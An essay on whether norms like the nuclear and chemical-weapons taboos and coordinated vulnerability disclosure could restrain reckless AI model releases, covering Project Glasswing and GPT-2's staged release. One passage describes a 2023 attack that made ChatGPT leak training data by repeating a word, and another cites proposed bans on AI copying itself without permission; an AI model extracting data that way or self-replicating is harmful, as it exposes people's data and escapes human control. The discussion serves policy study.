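The nuclear taboo's effect on decisions changed over time. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, examined American choices in the wars against Japan, in Korea, in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991. During the Korean War, Eisenhower and Dulles did not share the public's aversion to nuclear weapons but counted it as a reason against using them. During the Vietnam War, President Nixon could talk of a nuclear strike, but he and his adviser Henry Kissinger knew that other people's beliefs constrained them. By 1991 a senior official reportedly dismissed the idea with "We just don't do things like that." Korea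 fits the simple rule in the first section, in which decision-makers weigh disapproval along with other factors. By 1991 they had apparently stopped considering nuclear use as an option, but this change took nearly forty years.

### The accidental ban on gas

Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* traces the stigma against poison gas to the Hague Conference of 1899, where delegates banned asphyxiating shells before anyone had developed them. They agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Germany still released chlorine in the trenches of the First World War, and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to bits.

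After the First World War, chemical companies and advocates of gas warfare exaggerated the danger of gas, hoping to win tariffs and save the army's gas warfare departments. Their opponents repeated the claims, and the publicity led to new efforts to ban gas. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state pushed through a complete ban on first use against the unanimous advice of a subcommittee of experts. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Delegates accepted each new ban partly because they believed they were only restating an old one.

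Price judges the strength of the taboo by the excuses of those who break it. Germany had defended gas as humane, and an American senator still did in the 1920s. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s but did not admit it until the last year of the war, when it claimed a right of self-defence while endorsing the general prohibition. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* summarizes Price's view of the taboo as a dotted line that became a solid red one over a century.

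The taboo against chemical weapons developed as a mark of civilized conduct among European states, which made it easier to set aside against people those states did not consider civilized. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, it argued that Ethiopia was not a civilized nation.

### Other reasons for not using the weapons

Fear of retaliation in kind surely explains much of the caution between Washington and Moscow, but it cannot explain every case in which a government held back from using gas or nuclear weapons. The United States had a near monopoly on nuclear weapons for most of their first decade, yet it did not use them during crises over Berlin, Korea and the islands off the Chinese coast. It also did not gas Japanese troops in the caves of the Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective and Japan, according to Price and Tannenwald, posed no threat of retaliation.

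Another possibility is that the weapons had little military value. Gas depends on the wind, and soldiers can protect themselves against it. Price and Tannenwald reply that armies often judged gas useful, and that where armies were unprepared to use it, the stigma was a large part of the reason. Their reply has some merit, but if poor preparation, public opposition and even the special dread of retaliation all count as effects of the taboo, little evidence could count against their theory.

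The political scientist T. V. Paul calls non-use a tradition, a weaker word than taboo. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he argues that states could hardly plan for nuclear strikes, as several do, if they found them unthinkable. In his view, leaders hold back because a strike would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent for others, and a long record of restraint makes the consequences worse for the first country to break it. Tannenwald answers a similar argument from the political scientist Scott Sagan by pointing out that leaders themselves have spoken of a taboo and felt a moral obligation.

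Paul's version may be more useful for thinking about AI developers, because it relies on reputation and does not require anyone to find an act unthinkable. But a tradition needs a record of restraint, and developers of open models have mostly released their models rather than held them back.

### Asking the public

Tannenwald relied mainly on what leaders said and did. Later researchers surveyed ordinary citizens, and Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, concluded that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons.

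They worked with the polling firm YouGov, which assembled five groups of about 150 people, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. In one experiment, participants read an invented news story about a terrorist group with stolen Russian nuclear weapons at a base in Syria. Some read that a nuclear and a conventional attack each had a 90% chance of destroying the base. Others read that the conventional attack was less likely to succeed. *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a commentary on an early version of the study, reports that a small majority preferred the nuclear attack when it had a 90% chance of success and the conventional attack had 70%. With groups of 150, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so this may not have been a majority of the public. But people who found nuclear weapons unthinkable would not be so sensitive to a 20-point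 difference in effectiveness. Those who still opposed the nuclear attack mostly feared the precedent, as Paul's theory would predict.

Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Their survey, which YouGov ran in July 2015, asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock the government into surrender. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* describes three versions of the bombing. When a conventional attack would kill 100,000 civilians, 67% preferred it to the invasion. When a nuclear attack would kill the same number, 55.6% did. Since the death toll is the same, the gap of about 11 points roughly measures how much people minded the weapon itself. In the third version, a nuclear attack would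 kill two million civilians. Almost 60% would approve of it, Sagan told an audience at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). More people may approve of an attack than prefer it, since someone who would choose the invasion might still support a president who chose the bomb.

American support for the original bombings had meanwhile fallen. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares polls from 1945 and 2015. The share of Americans who supported dropping both bombs fell from 53.5% to 28.5%, and the share who wished Truman had quickly used many more fell from 22.7% to 2.9%. The stigma evidently grew over those seventy years, but it can still weaken when people imagine their own soldiers dying.

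*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from autumn 2024 in which 2,957 American adults read versions of the Iran story. The sample was meant to have equal numbers of men and women and of Republicans and Democrats. Expected American deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention any. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of soldiers at risk, but even 100 expected deaths produced significant support. People were also less willing to support a strike that would save 8,000 soldiers if 12,000 would still die than if it reduced losses to zero.

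The participants then saw a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians alongside one that would kill two million. Slovic and colleagues found that the comparison could make the smaller strike look like a "lesser evil" even to people who would otherwise have been appalled by it. An AI developer with a dangerous model could benefit in the same way from a competitor whose model is more dangerous.

Research in other countries gives the taboo little more support. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found that opinion in Britain, France and Israel, as in the United States, depended heavily on how effective the nuclear weapon would be. American officials had predicted in 1950 that foreigners would condemn a nuclear war even if Americans rallied behind it. Schwartz (2024) tested this prediction by surveying people in the United States and India and varying which country used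 the weapon. He reports in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use even when a foreign country was responsible. Support was no lower for an ally's strike than for one by the respondent's own government. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had less reason to fear retaliation. But the result still counts against Paul's argument as well as Tannenwald's, because a country loses little reputation if half the public in friendly countries approves.

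Other surveys suggest a much stronger norm. Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) draws on a YouGov survey of 1,500 US residents, half of them serving or former military personnel. UMass Amherst, the lab's home institution, reports that 83% thought it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. The question did not present the strike as a way to save soldiers' lives. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran part of the Iran experiment in 2020 and found that people became less willing to bomb civilians when the survey prompted them to consider ethics or law.

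I expect developers to behave similarly. Nearly all of them would agree that a reckless release is wrong, but fewer would still agree if a particular release seemed likely to save their company.

The nuclear taboo may be stronger among the people who decide on nuclear strikes than among the public. *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* notes that virtually nobody in either party in Washington had talked seriously about a preventive nuclear war against Iran, although such wars had attracted some policymakers fifty years earlier. This would be good news for a campaign aimed at AI developers, who are also a professional elite, but a nuclear elite is small and its members know one another, while AI developers are scattered.

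### Three failures

The Soviet Union helped found the norm against biological weapons and then broke it on an enormous scale. The Soviet government was one of three that held the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization that employed thousands of scientists to develop weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government admitted the truth only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

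The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could get credit for renouncing these weapons while it continued to make them. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. A norm loses much of its force when people assume their rivals are breaking it, and many AI developers already assume that if they hold a model back, someone else will publish a similar one.

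Syria broke the taboo on chemical weapons in August 2013, when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was reinforcing the taboo. Governments and the press condemned the attack, both sides in the war denied responsibility, and Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons.

E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists reasons to doubt Price's argument. The United States, France and Britain did not carry out the punitive strikes they had discussed, the UN Security Council could not agree on how to assign blame, and few of those responsible seemed likely to face trial. Later events weakened the argument further. In 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war,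 attributed almost all of them to the Syrian government, and dated about 90% of them after Ghouta.

Price was right that Syria's denials paid tribute to the norm, because a government that denies an attack admits that such attacks are shameful. But the shame did not prevent the next attack, and the denials made it easier for Syria's allies to keep defending it. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018, after further gas attacks, so the stigma did help bring about some punishment.

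Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, taught that killing could benefit the victim's soul, so the sect did not need to deny to itself what it was doing. He also expected an apocalyptic war. The sect recruited trained scientists and built its own sarin plant. It killed eight people with the gas in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, when it was trying to disrupt a police investigation. Thousands more needed treatment.

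The outside world's horror had no visible influence on Asahara's decisions. In terms of the simple rule, he gave almost no weight to any audience except himself and his followers, whereas al-Qaida's leaders at least cared what other Muslims thought of their choice of weapons. Lack of skill restrained Aum more than stigma did. Its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax failed, the latter because it used a harmless vaccine strain, and the sarin it released on the subway was impure. An AI model that could correct such mistakes would remove the obstacle that saved lives. A taboo can't be expected to stop a future Aum from using such a model, so it would have to restrain the developers who might supply one.

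### Could a reckless AI release become taboo?

Some people have begun to class AI models with nuclear weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead class AI with ordinary technologies. They think that limits on its spread will become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that concentrating AI in a few companies would make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse, as societies have done with other technologies.

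Even people who accept Hinton's comparison would need to agree on where to draw the line. Early defenders of nuclear weapons said that weapons are morally neutral and that only their use matters. The taboo prevailed because its supporters rejected this view and condemned all nuclear use, large or small. That made the line clear, but keeping it clear meant forgoing some technologies. In 1978 President Carter shelved the neutron bomb, a small weapon with reduced blast, after protesters and critics feared that it would blur the line, although it was arguably no more inhumane than the warheads America already had. The United States also gave up "peaceful nuclear explosions" for industrial purposes, partly because they might accustom the world to nuclear blasts.

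"Do not release a reckless model" is not a line of this kind, because it leaves every developer to judge whether its own model is reckless. The most optimistic developer will go ahead, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. A rule against publishing any model above a certain size would be much clearer. The EU's AI Act already uses a similar threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But few people feel moral horror when a model exceeds a numerical limit. A size rule would also condemn many useful models and miss smaller ones that become just as dangerous through better training.

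Thousands of researchers pledged in 2018 not to help build autonomous weapons, and campaigners against these weapons have met a similar difficulty. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021) that the successful campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers are a poor model, because autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have. A general-purpose AI model may likewise have dangerous knowledge alongside many harmless abilities.

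A taboo is easier to maintain when people can see violations of it. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas the Soviet Union could blame an anthrax leak on contaminated meat. The release of an AI model is usually public, but the harm may come months later from a modified copy on a private computer, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker used. Campaigners could then condemn the release only for a danger that its developer disputes.

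The number of actors is an even greater problem. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and Tannenwald thinks the weapons' slow spread gave the taboo time to form. A newly published AI model can spread within hours, too fast for a taboo to develop first.

Treaties have had mixed results. A treaty banned gas before armies had the weapon, whereas the nuclear taboo developed without any general legal prohibition. A treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in 2021, but no country that has them has joined it. Biopreparat shows that a treaty without inspection can even provide cover for a violator. No treaty currently forbids releasing dangerous AI models.

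The history of gas offers some encouragement to people who want to act early, because the delegates at The Hague found it easy to give up a weapon they did not have. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Its suggested prohibitions include controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without human permission. A month later, a statement from the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. But AI companies, unlike the delegates of 1899, would be giving up something they regard as enormously valuable.

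The researcher Katja Grace thinks this need not be decisive. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), she points out that people often forgo valuable technologies, such as human cloning, which countries have barely pursued even without an explicit agreement. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had broken the related norm against editing the genes of future children. Scientists around the world condemned him, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The reaction probably discouraged imitators, but the prison sentence makes it hard to tell how much the disapproval contributed.

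A taboo is most likely to form around models trained for a single, plainly repugnant purpose, such as designing pathogens or making sexual images of children. People already regard those acts with horror, so campaigners would only need to extend an existing taboo to the tool. The taboo would not cover a developer who publishes a powerful general-purpose model and regrets that it also contains a good deal of information about pathogens.

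## Vulnerability disclosure in computer security: a restraint norm that spread without a central authority

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker in private and wait some weeks before telling anyone else. This custom is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and in most cases no law requires it. The researchers include employees of large companies, students, hobbyists and people known only by a pseudonym, so they are about as scattered as AI developers. The custom restrains most of them even though early publication does not provoke the horror that nerve gas does.

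### From Bugtraq to the 90-day deadline

The custom grew out of a long dispute between software vendors and the people who found flaws in their products. From 1988, finders could report flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, a US-funded body at Carnegie Mellon University, which passed the reports to vendors and kept the details quiet. Many finders thought vendors took this secrecy as permission to leave flaws unfixed. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an email list on which members published flaws in full, often with code that exploited them. Vendors complained, and members replied that vendors fixed flaws only when embarrassed.

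Written disclosure policies appeared around 2000, some of the first by people who found flaws themselves. A hacker called Rain Forest Puppy published one that gave a vendor five working days to answer a report and asked the finder to delay publication while the vendor kept cooperating. CERT announced the same year that it would publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch. In 2001 Microsoft's security manager, Scott Culp, condemned full publication as "information anarchy", but this did not settle the dispute, and a new email list called Full Disclosure opened the next year.

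Vendors called private reporting "responsible disclosure", which implied that every alternative was irresponsible. Microsoft replaced the phrase with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), conceding that an "endless debate" over the old term was getting in the way of collaboration. In Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures Microsoft urges*, the researcher Dino Dai Zovi welcomed the change because he considered the old term loaded. He thought the policy was otherwise "more evolutionary than revolutionary", and he wanted Microsoft to accept a 60-day limit that Google had just proposed. It is hard to tell how much the new name achieved, but finders could adopt it without admitting they had been wrong.

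Under the older form of coordination, the vendor decided when the finder could publish. Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team, which began in 2014, therefore gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. It could not impose this deadline on other finders, but many copied it. Anthropic called 90 days the industry standard in its policy for flaws found by its own AI models.

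### One flaw, from private report to public credit

Billions of devices use the cryptography library wolfSSL to check whom they are communicating with. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would let an attacker forge certificates. The attacker could then host a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

The policy then in force, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), describes the usual next steps. A human researcher confirms the finding, and Anthropic then sends a private report to the maintainers, the people who look after the code, with a candidate patch if it has one. The maintainers check the report, judge how serious the flaw is and write a fix. If they do not reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. If they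 are making progress as day 90 approaches, they can ask for 14 more days.

Many users are slow to install patches and remain at risk after the patch is released. Anthropic's policy was therefore to wait another 45 days after release before publishing full technical details. The flaw also gets a number in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) lists the wolfSSL flaw as CVE-2026-5194 on a dashboard of its discoveries.

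Project Zero's timetable from 2021 to November 2026 was slightly different. If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch. In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. A patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the details immediately, unless the vendor had promised a patch within the next 14 days.

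A finder who keeps quiet may worry that somebody else will claim the discovery first. The finder could prove priority without helping an attacker by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, as Anthropic does for each finding on its dashboard. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the details are public, anyone can check that they match it.

### Why finders wait

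A finder loses little by waiting to publish. Suppose, using the simple rule from the first section, that publishing a flaw today is worth 4. Publishing in three months may be worth only 3, because the news is older, but the vendor adds public thanks and a cash reward (a bounty) worth another 2 together. The total for waiting is 5, so the finder does better by waiting even if nobody disapproves of publishing right away.

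These numbers are invented, but the rewards exist. Microsoft's security site has pages for bounty programs, acknowledgements and a leaderboard of researchers. Credited discoveries also help people find work in security. But the policies of 2000 came before most bounty programs, and HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher* overlooks them when it argues that coordinated disclosure exists only because companies paid for private reports. Money probably matters most to finders who care little about their peers' opinion.

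Finders who publish without warning the vendor can win some of the same rewards. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft analyst quoted by HotHardware, points to Microsoft's long history of hiring such people. Skilled finders earn status in this community whether or not they waited to publish.

The deadline also lets finders keep quiet without giving up their leverage, because a vendor that ignores a report will see the flaw published while its customers are still exposed. This threat of publication is deterrence by punishment, and a private individual can carry it out. Each side also has a reason to uphold the norm, because it restrains the other side. By contrast, campaigns against dangerous model releases usually ask only the developer for restraint.

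### Do deadlines speed up patches?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) provides the best-known early evidence, using records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not handled, which suggests that a trusted intermediary also helps.

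The effect is not obvious in the raw data, which cover 2001 to 2003. Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long the flaws survived and found that the curve did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Finders may have been more likely to keep the most serious flaws private, and vendors patch serious flaws faster. That could hide a real effect of publicity, but the 29-day figure then depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of publicity from that of severity.

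Project Zero's own, more recent figures cover 1,927 flaws subject to its deadline between February 2015 and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension, or 96.9% in total. Project Zero disclosed the remaining 60 without a patch. Vendors fixed four in five of the flaws still open at day 90 within the next two weeks, so they were evidently timing their work to the deadline.

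An earlier claim of success deserves less trust. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 154 Project Zero bugs, 85% of them within 90 days. For the 73 bugs filed and fixed since the previous October, the share was 95%. Both figures leave out unfixed bugs, and the second covers only a few months, so the bugs it counts can hardly have taken long to fix.

None of these figures includes a comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. For comparison, Project Zero offers its recollection of the earlier decade, and it describes one vendor that responded 40% faster over seven years. But it acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from vendors taking longer to address flaws reported by less famous finders.

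The security company Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that publishing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies hurry. This finding differs from Project Zero's results but is compatible with them. The Kenna study looked only at flaws that attackers did exploit, and the threat of publication may push a vendor to act, while actually publishing mostly helps attackers. Finders therefore want a threat credible enough that they seldom have to carry it out.

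### Finders who refuse

In the spring of 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published attacks on six unpatched flaws in Microsoft products, apparently out of a personal grievance against the company. Microsoft called such disclosures "never justifiable". Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* reports that some people regarded the researcher as a malicious actor and others as a kind of Robin Hood.

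Microsoft's statement also mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit, which many researchers read as a threat of prosecution. Microsoft denied this within days, but by then people were arguing about the company's conduct rather than the researcher's. In SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher* (2026), Beaumont says he doesn't necessarily support Nightmare Eclipse but objects to calling the publication of such flaws criminal. He also criticizes Microsoft for removing the researcher's account from GitHub, its code-sharing site, while GitHub still hosted code for attacking competitors' products. Other researchers also complained about how Microsoft had treated their own reports.

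Nightmare Eclipse kept disclosing vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* counted a tenth disclosure in August. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another in September, when the researcher turned out to be a former Microsoft employee. Microsoft's condemnation was never likely to deter someone who wanted to harm the company, and it also lost Microsoft the sympathy of some researchers who followed the norm themselves.

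A researcher known as "bikini" had no such grudge. In June 2026 bikini began publishing a collection that grew to more than 30 attacks on open-source software, including the Linux kernel and the VLC media player, without telling the maintainers. OpenAI's models had helped to find the flaws. Bikini argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* that open disclosure speeds up patching and draws newcomers into the field. A security analyst told the magazine that attackers were already exploiting the most serious of the flaws. The collection carried a warning against malicious use ("Cybercrime is cringe"), so bikini shared the community's disapproval of crime but rejected its rule about waiting to publish. Bikini had followed that rule before, but did not treat breaking it as taboo.

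These two cases don't show that the norm has collapsed. Microsoft says it works with hundreds of researchers a year through coordinated disclosure. One defector does limited damage here, because the vendor can still patch a flaw that someone publishes early, as Microsoft did with four of the first six.

### Project Glasswing and the flood of AI-found flaws

Coordinated disclosure developed when a skilled person needed a lot of time to find a serious flaw. Anthropic judged that its Mythos Preview model had changed this. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to the model before any general release so that they could repair important software first. Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high-severity or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing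 the model.

Anthropic also scanned open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. It paid outside security firms to check the model's findings, offered patches where it could, and tried to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports. Some maintainers still asked it to slow down. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* shows the backlog, and the May figures come from a message by Coopersmith (2026).

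| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, while the number still waiting for a patch tripled. But many of the reports were recent, and 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms.

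The security company VulnCheck was harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 37,966 findings with the 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger. That comparison is unfair to both Anthropic and the maintainers, since nobody had yet sent most of the 37,966 candidates to a maintainer, and the dashboard lists 629 patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which compared the two sets of figures, also notes that outsiders cannot count what partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on volunteers is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a separate Anthropic scanning service.

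Disclosers have shortened their deadlines even though the system is overloaded, because a secret flaw no longer stays secret for long. Suppose someone else has a 2% chance of finding the same flaw each month. Over a 90-day wait, the chance is about 6%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, it becomes 49% over 90 days but only 20% over 30. The percentages are invented, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest.

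Project Zero reached a similar conclusion that November. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with few exceptions, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team also stopped waiting an extra month after a patch before publishing, since attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

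Vendors warned Project Zero that they might stop trying if they could not meet a deadline. The objection is serious because a threat only motivates people who can comply, and Project Zero phased in the shorter limits partly for this reason. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins still warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic had meanwhile let some serious flaws pass its own 90-day limit without publishing them, and in November it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension was probably good for users, but vendors will take the next deadline less seriously if they expect another one.

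### Releasing a model is different from disclosing a flaw

Glasswing applied the logic of coordinated disclosure to a whole model. Anthropic told defenders first and gave them time to prepare. It could do this because it kept the weights on its own computers and chose who had access. At first the partners worked under confidentiality agreements, which some of them had requested. Anthropic later relaxed the agreements so partners could share findings with other companies and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*.

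A developer who publishes weights can give defenders the same head start only before the release, and afterwards there may be no patch for what the model makes possible. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers early on against borrowing their publication rules from computer security. They ask whether publishing knowledge helps attackers more than defenders, which depends on whether attackers would have obtained it anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether defenders can find and spread a remedy. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence because a vendor can write a patch and send it to every user, but many harmful uses of AI have no comparable remedy.

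By this test, a model that is good at finding software flaws is one of the easier cases, because defenders can use it to produce patches. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is much harder. The remedy might be a vaccine, which takes months at best to develop and then has to reach millions of people. No vendor is responsible for the weakness, so a disclosure deadline would not pressure anyone to fix it.

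OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and the Chinese developer Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 both resemble the time security researchers wait before publishing a flaw. But according to Anthropic, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks each to patch. A two-week delay may be enough for a well-staffed company to fix an urgent problem, but it would barely reduce the backlog in the table.

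The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, tried to write publication norms for AI. In 2021 it recommended that research leaders consider harmful consequences early in a project and commend researchers who identify them, and that conferences include such consequences in peer review. Commending caution is a sensible way to give it some of the prestige that a credited discovery brings in security. But an AI researcher who withholds a paper or a model for good never gets the publication that a security researcher gets after waiting, so the praise has to make up for a much larger loss.

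The custom transfers far better to flaws in AI systems. In 2023 researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such reporting routine through standard report forms, bounties and legal protection for good-faith researchers. It also calls for a shared centre to pass reports between companies, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

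These proposals suit companies that host their own models better than the makers of open-weight models, who can repair only the next version.

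## GPT-2 and GPT-4chan: peer pressure on single releases

The maker of an open-weight model has to settle any doubts about it before publication. In February 2019 OpenAI tried to do this in public with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, that could write several coherent paragraphs on familiar subjects. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong one.

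Three years later Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher, published a model he had trained on one of the most hateful forums on the internet, and hundreds of his peers condemned him by name. Few cases will be easier for delegitimization than these two, because in each the profession was arguing about a single release and could speak directly to the people responsible.

### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish it themselves. It hoped that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss it. In May 2019 it decided to release larger versions in stages, and meanwhile shared the biggest ones with selected partners.

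| 2019 | Parameters published | Share of the full model | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Fear of deceptive and abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

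After nine months, OpenAI and its partners understood the danger better but still had no reliable defence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size one 6.72, so OpenAI reckoned that releasing the full model would add little. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

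The behaviour of other developers was more promising for a norm. OpenAI reported in August that Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted similar staged approaches. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own model. None of the groups known to have replicated GPT-2 had yet published a full-size copy. Some may have held back for commercial reasons, but no law required them to.

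Much of the profession, however, disapproved of OpenAI. Researchers in 2019 generally expected each other to publish, and OpenAI, despite its name, had broken that custom over a model that still made basic errors, sometimes describing fires burning under water. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, recalls in *Import AI 375* (2024) that people saw the decision as odd marketing for a trinket, an affront to academic norms, or the work of young people making claims about a world they did not understand. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute, who doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted" even though his own institute had held back a large model.

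The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that AI research could only continue sustainably if researchers considered misuse before publishing. But the day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for publication, without claiming to know the right answer.

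The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is hard to test, because a sincere developer and a cynical one would both issue dramatic warnings about their own product. OpenAI did spend nine months on research with outsiders and then publish everything, which is more than a publicity stunt required. But people did not need proof to be suspicious. Partnership on AI, whose project on publication norms OpenAI joined that year, says one of its worries is that a company could claim to be acting responsibly when it is really protecting its intellectual property. Every later developer that held a model back faced the same suspicion.

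### Leahy holds back, two graduates publish

On 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy, a 24-year-old student, announced that he had trained a full-size copy of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. Google had provided the main computing power for free, and he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. He thought the model might help society deal with online misinformation. He also asked readers to convince him that he was wrong.

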